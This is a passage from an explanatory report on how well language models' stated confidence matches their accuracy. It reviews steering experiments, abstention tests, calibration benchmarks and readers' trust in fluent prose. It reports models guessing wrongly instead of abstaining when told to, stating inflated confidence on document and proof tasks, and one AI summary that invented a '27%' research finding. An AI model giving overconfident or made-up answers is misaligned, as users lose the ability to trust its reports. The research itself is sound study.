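All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, so these components raise the model's confidence in the answer it gave without detecting whether that answer is true (Zhao et al.).

This conclusion holds for the cases they selected. In other cases, replacing the wrong answer with the correct one raised the model's confidence. When the researchers repeated the analysis on those cases, the ten most important components were entirely different. The components in the table therefore explain one kind of overconfident error rather than stated confidence in general.

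### Whether lowering confidence makes it useful

Zhao and colleagues next tried to correct the ratings by changing the ten most important components while the model wrote its confidence. One method replaced their outputs with averages. The other, steering, subtracted part of the vector associated with overconfidence. Since the model had already written its answers, its accuracy stayed the same. The table gives the results for all questions, at the steering strength that produced the lowest ECE:

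| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |

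The most impressive result is Llama's ECE of 0.020 on PopQA. But a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy *a* also has an ECE of 0, as in the earlier example of 60% on all twenty answers. Its Brier score is:

Brier score = *a* × (1 − *a*)

A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and Llama scored 0.161.

The results at other steering strengths strengthen the suspicion that Llama's confidence had become nearly constant:

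| Steering strength (Llama, PopQA) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

When the steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE improved but the Brier score got worse. Accuracy didn't change, so confidence probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. With more steering, the Brier score stayed close to 0.16, and replacing the components' outputs with averages gave the same 0.161. Both results would be expected if Llama gave almost every answer the same low confidence. An AUROC would settle the question, but Zhao and colleagues judged the repair by ECE, Brier score and plots of confidence against accuracy. On this evidence, a strength of 0.5 is the better choice despite its higher ECE.

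Qwen's confidence ratings retained some information about which PopQA answers were correct. Its average confidence of 66.1% and ECE of 0.492 imply an accuracy of about 17%, if it was overconfident at every level. Always stating 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141, slightly worse than the 0.130 achieved with steering. On MMLU, Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.263 after steering was worse than the 0.234 it would get by always stating 62.5%.

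Developers can also correct confidence with simpler methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a formula to past ratings and their outcomes, then uses it to convert new ratings. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than steering in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, with 0.008 against 0.020 for Llama on PopQA. They present steering mainly as further evidence that they found the right components. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to token-level confidence by switching off a few attention heads.

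### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If a model's hidden states indicate how likely its answer is to be right, the model could in principle use that information when it states its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared this internal signal with stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used base models.

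Researchers had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share it got right for each one. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after they grouped questions of similar accuracy. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. For this probe, they asked the model to say how sure it was that it could solve each problem, without solving it.

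Each probe reads the hidden state along its own direction. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity of about 0.02, so the probes' directions were hardly more alike than random ones.

This alone doesn't prove that stated confidence ignores accuracy. Take three invented hidden states of two numbers each:

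- (1, 1)
- (2, 2)
- (3, 3)

The direction (1, 0) picks out the first number and (0, 1) picks out the second. They are at right angles, but they rank the three states identically. The correlation between the two signals across questions matters more than the angle between their directions. Miao and Ungar measured this correlation using groups of five directions for each signal, and the strongest they found in any layer was 0.40, so the link between accuracy and stated confidence is weak.

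The angle also depends on how one measures it. When the researchers subtracted average hidden states, as in the steering experiments on Gemma, the similarity reached 0.26. When they asked the model for a confidence rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63, so the two directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances. But they asked for the rating first and took the hidden states before the model wrote anything, so written reasoning can't be the cause, though the instruction to solve the problem might be.

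To steer stated confidence, researchers asked models the same question with different notes attached, such as "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities". They subtracted the hidden states that led to low ratings from those that led to high ones, which gave a vector they could add or subtract. Doing so moved Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to between 18% and 86%. Vectors from base models also worked on the chat versions. Since the notes told the model how confident to be, the vector may partly capture instruction-following.

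Their repair combines the probe with steering:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem.
2. The software looks up the steering strength that usually produces that level of stated confidence.
3. The model states its confidence while the software steers it by that amount.
4. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so its answers don't change.

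On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE considerably:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This method can lower confidence on hard problems and raise it on easy ones, which a single steering strength for all questions cannot do. But these figures are hard to compare with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Miao and Ungar compared the average of 50 ratings with the share of 50 solutions that were right. The useful information also comes from the probe, so a program with access to the hidden states could show the user the probe's estimate directly, without making the model write it.

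### Whether the three studies agree

The studies asked different models to rate different things:

| Study | Models | What the model rated | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B (chat) | An answer it had given | Right and wrong answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two 3B chat models | An answer it had given | Wrong answers rated above the truth |
| Miao and Ungar | Mainly 7–8B base models | Its chance of solving a problem | Problems it would get right or wrong |

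The Gemma study describes a sophisticated assessment of the answer, whereas the study of the 3B models describes components that don't respond to truth. Both could be right if they concern different stages. Gemma stored its assessment at the line break, while Zhao and colleagues changed the last position before the rating. A model could store a reasonable assessment and then inflate it when writing the number. Checking this would require both analyses on the same model and the same questions.

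The studies more consistently show that stated confidence is largely separate from the signals that accompany a right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, only three of the ten components most important for stated confidence were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer. Miao and Ungar's finding of a separation also has a parallel in a larger chat model. In the follow-up on Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.007 between the direction that predicts whether the model will accept its answer and one that estimates from the question whether it knows the answer.

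The models seem to treat implausible answers differently. Gemma rejected substituted answers more reliably the less plausible they were. In Qwen2.5-3B, unrelated answers such as "board game" lowered the confidence signal by 8.68 on average, about as much as the right answers did (8.50). The difference might be due to model size (Gemma is about nine times as large), the selection of cases or the different measures.

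Miao and Ungar conclude that poorly calibrated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Cacioli reports a similar gap in chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence was close to chance, but probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Even a better readout would have limits, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 still misses many errors.

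### From internal confidence to "I don't know"

A confidence number that poorly predicts accuracy could still reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. In earlier experiments, researchers made a model answer or refuse by changing its features for familiar and unfamiliar names. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer also affects its behaviour.

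Researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each, and first required them to choose one. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted with a temperature to match accuracy, and separately asked each model to state its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. Its token-level confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

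This is only a correlation, so the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. For every 100 questions, the results were roughly:

| Steering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 20 | 14 | 66 |
| Towards high confidence | 50 | 43 | 7 |

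This shows that changing the hidden state can cause or prevent abstention, but the researchers may have changed more than confidence. They built the steering vector by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where it only slightly preferred one, so the vector could partly represent a tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of its effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the answers, but with five options to choose from, that shift is nearly the same as abstaining less.

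In another test, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds but didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100%. A model may have a usable confidence signal and still fail to act on it when instructed.

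Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token-level confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated number therefore carries information about whether the model will answer, which is evidence against it being merely a habitual phrase.

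That information is less useful for predicting whether the answer is right. A probe on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and its token-level confidence reached 0.62. Steering Gemma to abstain on two thirds of the questions raised the accuracy of its remaining answers only to 59.2%, from 53.7% when it answered almost everything.

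## How far stated confidence departs from accuracy in current models

When researchers lowered Gemma 3's internal confidence, it abstained more often. Users of commercial assistants can't adjust that signal, so they depend on the model to abstain when its confidence is low, or at least to state a percentage that matches its accuracy. Recent models differ widely on both.

### Answering instead of abstaining

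*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the company Artificial Analysis that measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative publications and filtered out those that leading models found too easy. Models must answer from memory, without web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and adds that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

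Another language model then sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply such as "I'm not certain of the exact value" as an abstention. The test's hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

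A rate of 86% means that, of the questions a model didn't get fully right, it answered 86% wrongly and abstained or was partly right on the rest. This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, and an accuracy of 57%. For every 100 questions, this means:

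- Not answered correctly: 100 − 57 = 43
- Answered wrongly: 43 × 0.86 ≈ **37**
- Partly right or abstained: 43 − 37 = **6**

The 57% comes from GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting and the 86% from the setting below it. The 37% calculated from them can be checked against the test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 20 at the highest setting, so its percentage wrong was 57 − 20 = 37, which matches. Leaving aside partly right answers, the model answered 94 of every 100 questions, and about 39% of those answers were wrong.

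The same article gives the hallucination rate and index of two competitors, from which one can work out the other columns:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly but came last on the index, because it guessed on nearly everything it didn't know. The index in effect deducts 1 point per error. When the test first appeared, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

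### Results for the newest models

Artificial Analysis revised its AA-Omniscience test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has both the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest index (67). The 12-point difference is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It gave no correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%, give or take several points because the published figures are rounded.

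According to an article Artificial Analysis published when the two models were released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. These rates are much lower than GPT-5.5's 86%, although that figure comes from the older set of questions. The most knowledgeable models of November 2026 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain.

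Google's Gemini 4 models abstain far more. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model with that rate answers at most 4% of all questions wrongly, even if its accuracy is very low. Abstaining this often also loses some right answers. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top places on the index, and the lowest of them scores 64. With a 4% rate, a model would beat that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so these two Gemini models must be less accurate than that.

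Which behaviour is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. A hypothetical cautious model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 4% would answer 1.6% of the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, it would score 58, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 3, it would score 55 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. The rate can also rise when a model makes only a few more errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older questions, the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones, so its index stayed the same.

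Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The test concentrates on specialized facts, and models take it without the search tools that many assistants use. Assistants with web access should therefore make fewer errors on everyday questions than these figures suggest.

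### Percentages that come close to accuracy

A model that answers a question it should have declined to answer could still warn the user by stating a low percentage for its confidence. The evidence on these percentages comes from models released up to the summer of 2026, one generation before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, reported results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. There were 50 questions of each kind:

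- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

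Each model answered every question three times, with a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. The last column of this table shows the Brier score the same model would get by always stating its average accuracy:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
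| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did far better than they would have by stating the same confidence for every answer, so their percentages carried information about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. It came out after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

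The mixture of questions made the task easier than it looks. A model can get a good score largely by identifying the type of question, since calculations are nearly always solvable and the kiosk question never is. The volunteer got 88% of the calculations right, 92% of the spatial questions, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Using these percentages as the stated confidence for each type would have given a Brier score of 0.157, achieving about half of the improvement from 0.208 to 0.105. The comparison with humans is weak because it rests on one person with internet access and a minute per question.

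On the unknowable questions, the better models' stated confidence was about 25%, but they were right considerably more often, perhaps because the wrong options were less plausible than the researchers intended. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

ConfidenceBench ranks Claude Opus 4.6 at the top and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the bottom. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues used repeated sampling on SimpleQA, however, Claude Opus 4.6 was badly overconfident and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest calibration error. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different questions and different confidence signals, but a user can't tell from either ranking which model is better calibrated in general.

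Models' stated confidence was also close to their accuracy when they judged pictures. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same instructions and the same 198 portraits. A third were real photographs, and the rest were AI-generated versions of the same people. For each portrait, the model answered "real" or "AI" and gave its confidence as a percentage. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five newly released ones in July.

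Most of the June models were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the most overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. Among the July models, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. The July models were also somewhat more confident when they were right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, while the largest such gap among the June models was 7.8 points.

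These gaps use balanced accuracy, which gives real photographs half the weight although they made up only a third of the pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 180 of the 198 portraits correctly, and measured against that 90.9% it would be only about 2 points overconfident. Claude Fable 5 had the best Brier score of all the models, 0.070, but most of that result comes from its high accuracy. It was right on 183 portraits, and stating 92% confidence every time would have given it the same score.

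The improvement from June to July is also less general than it appears. Several models in the June group had low accuracy, and these were the most overconfident. GPT-5.5, among the most accurate in that group, was already underconfident by 6.8 points.

### Confident errors in documents and open problems

GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when it had to search for its answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models the work of a junior financial analyst. They searched a folder of invented credit memos, committee minutes and market notices to answer 41 questions, each designed to require two to five linked facts. One question asks whether a fund may add to a position, which depends on the fund's current value and on a clause in its mandate. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition, and all the others as well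 in the "buried" condition.

Each model tried every question three times and had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Nearly all its percentages were the same, so they were almost no help in choosing which answers to check.

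Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale:

| Claude Fable 5's stated confidence | Clean: answers | Clean: right | Buried: answers | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 97 | 95% | 81 | 89% |
| 80–89% | 20 | 65% | 26 | 65% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 80% | 5 | 100% |
| Below 60% | 1 | 100% | 6 | 17% |

Sánchez compares the two models in the top row, where Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in the clean condition and 4.6 points too confident in the buried one, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 15.6 and 17.0 points too confident. In the second row, Claude Fable 5 stated about 86% confidence on average, but only 65% of its answers were right. Across all four rows, Claude Fable 5's expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.05 in the clean condition and 0.10 in the buried one, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

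Grading errors may explain part of these gaps. The automatic grader looked for particular strings of text, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million", making the model look overconfident. Under the original grading, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers in the buried condition. In a provisional regrading, this share fell to about 50%. The sample is also small, and Sánchez later found two of the 41 questions defective. The size of GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence is therefore uncertain, but the lack of variation in its stated confidence isn't affected, because the model gave those percentages before anyone graded the answers.

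In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unresolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. They told the model to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state its chance for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and several copies of itself running in parallel.

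The researchers excluded 13 of the conjectures. Eight had been settled before the model stated its chances, two were easier than the real problem because they lacked a condition, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. On the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. The researchers checked the proofs by computer.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
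|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model settled nine open conjectures, but its stated chances implied that it would settle about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a nearly finished proof. The conjecture it rated at 90%, for example, reduced to inequalities that it couldn't prove.

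The stated chances were still useful for choosing what to work on, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four (24%) of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and five (7%) of the other 70. This ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely linked problems.

The way the researchers chose the conjectures probably exaggerates the overconfidence. If a model's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, a list of its highest estimates will contain mostly problems it overestimated. The same would happen to a mathematician who listed only the problems that looked promising. The 51-point gap therefore applies to problems the model picked as solvable, and could be smaller for problems that someone else picks.

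### Different measurements of the same answers

The grading problem in the document search is one example of how the measuring method affects calibration. The prompt can matter even more when researchers compare stated confidence with token-level confidence. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token-level confidence when they computed token probabilities after the bare question, but a lower one when they computed them after the original prompt.

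Those were averages over 20 combinations of model and question set. The signal with the better AUROC changed in 13 of the 20, and in 8 of those the change was larger than statistical uncertainty could explain. A different signal was also better by ECE in 8 combinations. A researcher could have reported either signal as the better one from the same answers without making a mistake.

Average token-level confidence rose from about 15% after the bare question to 73% after the original prompt. A likely reason is that the original prompt calls for a short guess, so the reply is likely to begin with "Paris". After the bare question, the model might be more likely to begin a full sentence, which leaves less probability for "Paris" as the first word even if Paris is just as likely to be its answer. In one test, adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, was enough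 to remove stated confidence's lead in AUROC.

The average ECE barely reflects this change. It was about 0.31 in both cases, although token-level confidence was mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt.

Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave the models finished answers to rate, including two accepted names for the same thing. On average, the models rated the dataset's standard name 11.4 percentage points higher than the first alternative the dataset listed. They rated correct answers only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong answers generated by another model.

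Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but changing the prompt had a similar effect in models of up to 72 billion. Developers of software that hides answers below a certain confidence therefore need to choose the cut-off using the same prompt that the software will use. A cut-off of 70% would hide most answers when the prompt is the bare question, but show most of them with the original prompt.

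### Whether harder questions explain the gap

GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on portraits and overconfident on documents, and difficulty is an obvious possible reason. Sánchez also gave the models an easier test, in which they had to read values from pictures of charts and reason about them in one or two steps. Together with the other studies, this allows a comparison of the same models on tasks of different difficulty:

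| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: stated | Claude Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Portraits (balanced accuracy) | 92.9% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Documents, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |
| Open conjectures (Sol Ultra) | 61.7% | 10.3% | not tested | not tested |

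GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both lowered their stated confidence too little as the questions got harder. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% on both the charts and the documents, which was almost exactly right for the charts but 16 to 19 points too high for the documents. Claude Fable 5's average also hardly varied, but it was lower, so the model was underconfident on the charts and overconfident on the buried documents. On the open conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra lowered its estimates, but by far too little given how hard the problems were.

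Question difficulty explains much of why the same model can look calibrated in one study and overconfident in another. A good result on easy questions is weak evidence of calibration, because a model that always stated 98% confidence could achieve it too.

Question difficulty doesn't explain why models differ in calibration on the same questions. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's expected calibration error was twice as high. On the clean documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 6.5 points less accurate than Claude Fable 5 but 13 points more overconfident. Models can also be well calibrated on hard questions, as most of the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were on SimpleQA.

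The gap between stated confidence and accuracy has narrowed in the best models on multiple-choice questions, where several now state percentages within a few points of their accuracy. It persists when models have to find the answer in documents or write a proof. On those tasks, a model has to judge whether its own search or reasoning has gone wrong, and the final answer can look just as convincing after a small early error.

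Difficulty also affects how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested open models on school and university questions that translators had put into 16 African languages. For seven models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models were also right about half as often in the African languages, so the lower AUROC could be due to weaker confidence signals or to the questions being harder for them.

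Grimbly tried to separate the two by changing the English questions used for comparison. When Grimbly used only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared. The AUROC on the hardest tenth of the English questions was only 0.54. But when Grimbly matched questions across languages by their difficulty in English, most of the difference remained. This doesn't settle the matter, because a question that is easy in English can be hard for the model in Wolof, and accuracy was lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty.

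Stated confidence was even less reliable than token-level confidence in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429. In English the two were about equal. The two signals came from different prompts, which led to the same answer only 73% of the time in the African languages, but stated confidence was also worse when the answers matched. Kim and Kang's warning applies less here because the same signal always had the better AUROC in their tests with multiple-choice letters.

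For users, the poor ranking matters more than the inflated percentages. Suppose a model answers the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages. If it had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%. Grimbly corrected the token-level percentages separately for each model and language, which reduced the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05. The share of questions the model could answer at the English error rate stayed the same, because the correction did not change the order of the percentages.

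## Why fluent text tells a reader little about accuracy

Few users see token probabilities or ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They mostly judge an answer by how it reads, using habits they learned from human writing.

When a person writes precise, well-formed prose, readers who infer that the writer knows the subject are often right, because such prose takes effort. Someone who writes a clear paragraph about a treaty, with names and dates in the right order, has usually read about it. Someone who hasn't tends to be vague or say nothing, since a made-up date could be embarrassing.

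Fluency doesn't show whether a language model's answer is accurate, because the model writes "His birthday is 3 July" just as fluently whether or not it has stored the date. Its training text has far more examples of grammar than of any rare fact, and preference training favours assertive answers.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper he co-wrote in 2018. The summary stated that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. Illingworth noticed the error only because the paper was his own. He points out that such an exact figure makes a sentence feel as if somebody has checked it.

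### Fluency as a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a reader's mind:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent | true) ÷ P(fluent | false)

P(fluent | true) is the share of true answers that are fluent, and P(fluent | false) is the share of false ones that are. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, an answer's fluency should not change a reader's estimate of how likely it is to be true.

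Suppose a friend gives an exact date for a birthday 90% of the time when they know it and 10% of the time when they don't. An exact date is then nine times as likely if the friend knows the birthday, so hearing one raises the chance that they know it from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose that 99% of a model's true answers and 98% of its false ones are fluent:

0.99 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.01

If an answer is as likely to be true as false, its fluency raises the odds that it is true from 1 to 1 to 1.01 to 1, or from a 50% chance to about 50.3%. If the model is right 90% of the time on similar questions, fluency raises the chance from 90% to 90.1%. The model's record on such questions is a good reason to trust the answer, and fluency adds almost nothing to it.

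Garbled text would be much better evidence than fluent text, but a reader would rarely see it. In this example, 1% of true answers and 2% of false ones are garbled, so if an answer is garbled, the chance that it's true falls from 50% to 33%.

Several signs of polish together don't tell a reader much about accuracy either. Ten independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, would raise an even chance of accuracy to only about 52.5%. Correct grammar, a calm tone and a tidy layout also tend to occur together in model answers, so they are weaker evidence than independent features would be.

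### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

Readers may also trust fluent text without consciously inferring anything from its fluency. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

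The effect was small. The average judgements for the two colours differed by 0.13 standard deviations (*d* = 0.13). If the judgements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54% of the time. Later experiments found the same tendency with other changes in contrast and with different fonts.

Repetition has a stronger effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues estimated it at *d* = 0.49, or about 64% on the same scale. One common explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth.

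The habit of treating fluent text as true may come from experience, since people find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false. According to *When Fluency Signals Truth*, the effect of fluency depends on whether relying on it has worked for the person before. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate fluency with falsehood, and found this harder to teach when the fluency came from repeating statements than when it came from differences in colour. To learn a similar lesson, a chatbot user would need to check answers and find out which were wrong.

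These experiments give only indirect support for claims about language models, because they varied colour, font or repetition rather than the quality of the prose. Nearly all model answers are easy to read, so processing fluency can't explain why a reader trusts one answer more than another. It might lead readers to trust all of them slightly more than a badly written but accurate web page.

### How well readers recognize wrong answers

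Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested readers on model answers directly. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which date from 2022 to 2024. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token-level confidence:

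| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

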